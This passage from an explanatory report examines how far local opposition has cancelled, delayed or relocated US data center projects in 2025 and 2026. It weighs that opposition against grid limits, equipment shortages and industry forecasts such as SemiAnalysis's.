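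Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 25 projects in 2025, which would have needed 4.7 gigawatts of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). By the end of that year, developers had disclosed plans for 241 gigawatts, a third of which was under active development (Wood Mackenzie, 2026). Measured by power capacity, the cancellations were therefore about 2 percent of all disclosed plans, or 6 percent of the active ones. The projects cancelled in the first nine months of 2026 were worth more than twice those cancelled in all of 2025, but they were probably still only a small share of what developers had announced.

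Many announced projects would fail even if nobody opposed them. By April 2026, Texas's main grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that analysts at Bernstein think only about 35 percent of planned data centers are feasible. It also cites a count of 47 large projects that had fallen through in 2026, whatever the cause, and names high interest rates and weak bond markets as causes alongside local resistance.

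Equipment is also scarce. Several major manufacturers of electrical equipment are fully booked for the next three to four years, and one small transformer part takes three to five years to arrive. Moody's considered the shortage of computer chips a more urgent constraint than local opposition.

### Has opposition slowed the national buildout?

Researchers disagree about how much of the planned construction is late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that power shortages, community opposition and scarce grid equipment would delay 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts of capacity due to open that year, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction.

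Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of those projects were never likely to open in 2026. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the data centers that hyperscalers build themselves by about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented ones by less than 5 percent. The firm sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, but it checks construction with satellite images and had correctly predicted several delays.

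However, SemiAnalysis's method leaves out many of the projects that residents stop. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned when its governor vetoed the statewide pause. But the project in Jay that led to the veto was large enough to need an exemption from a 20 MW limit. SemiAnalysis apparently considered it too uncertain to count. The forecast is good evidence that opposition has barely affected openings in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028 and later, when many of the projects now in dispute would have opened.

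So far, local opposition seems mainly to have moved data center projects and made them more expensive. As long as the supply of chips and transformers limits construction, the country builds about as much after a cancellation as before, because another developer can buy the equipment the canceled project would have used. Opposition would slow the national buildout if developers ran short of sites with both power and permission to build.

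That could happen within a few years, because opposition also makes the power shortage harder to solve. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection increasingly build their own gas plants, which need air permits and pipelines and give neighbors another reason to object.
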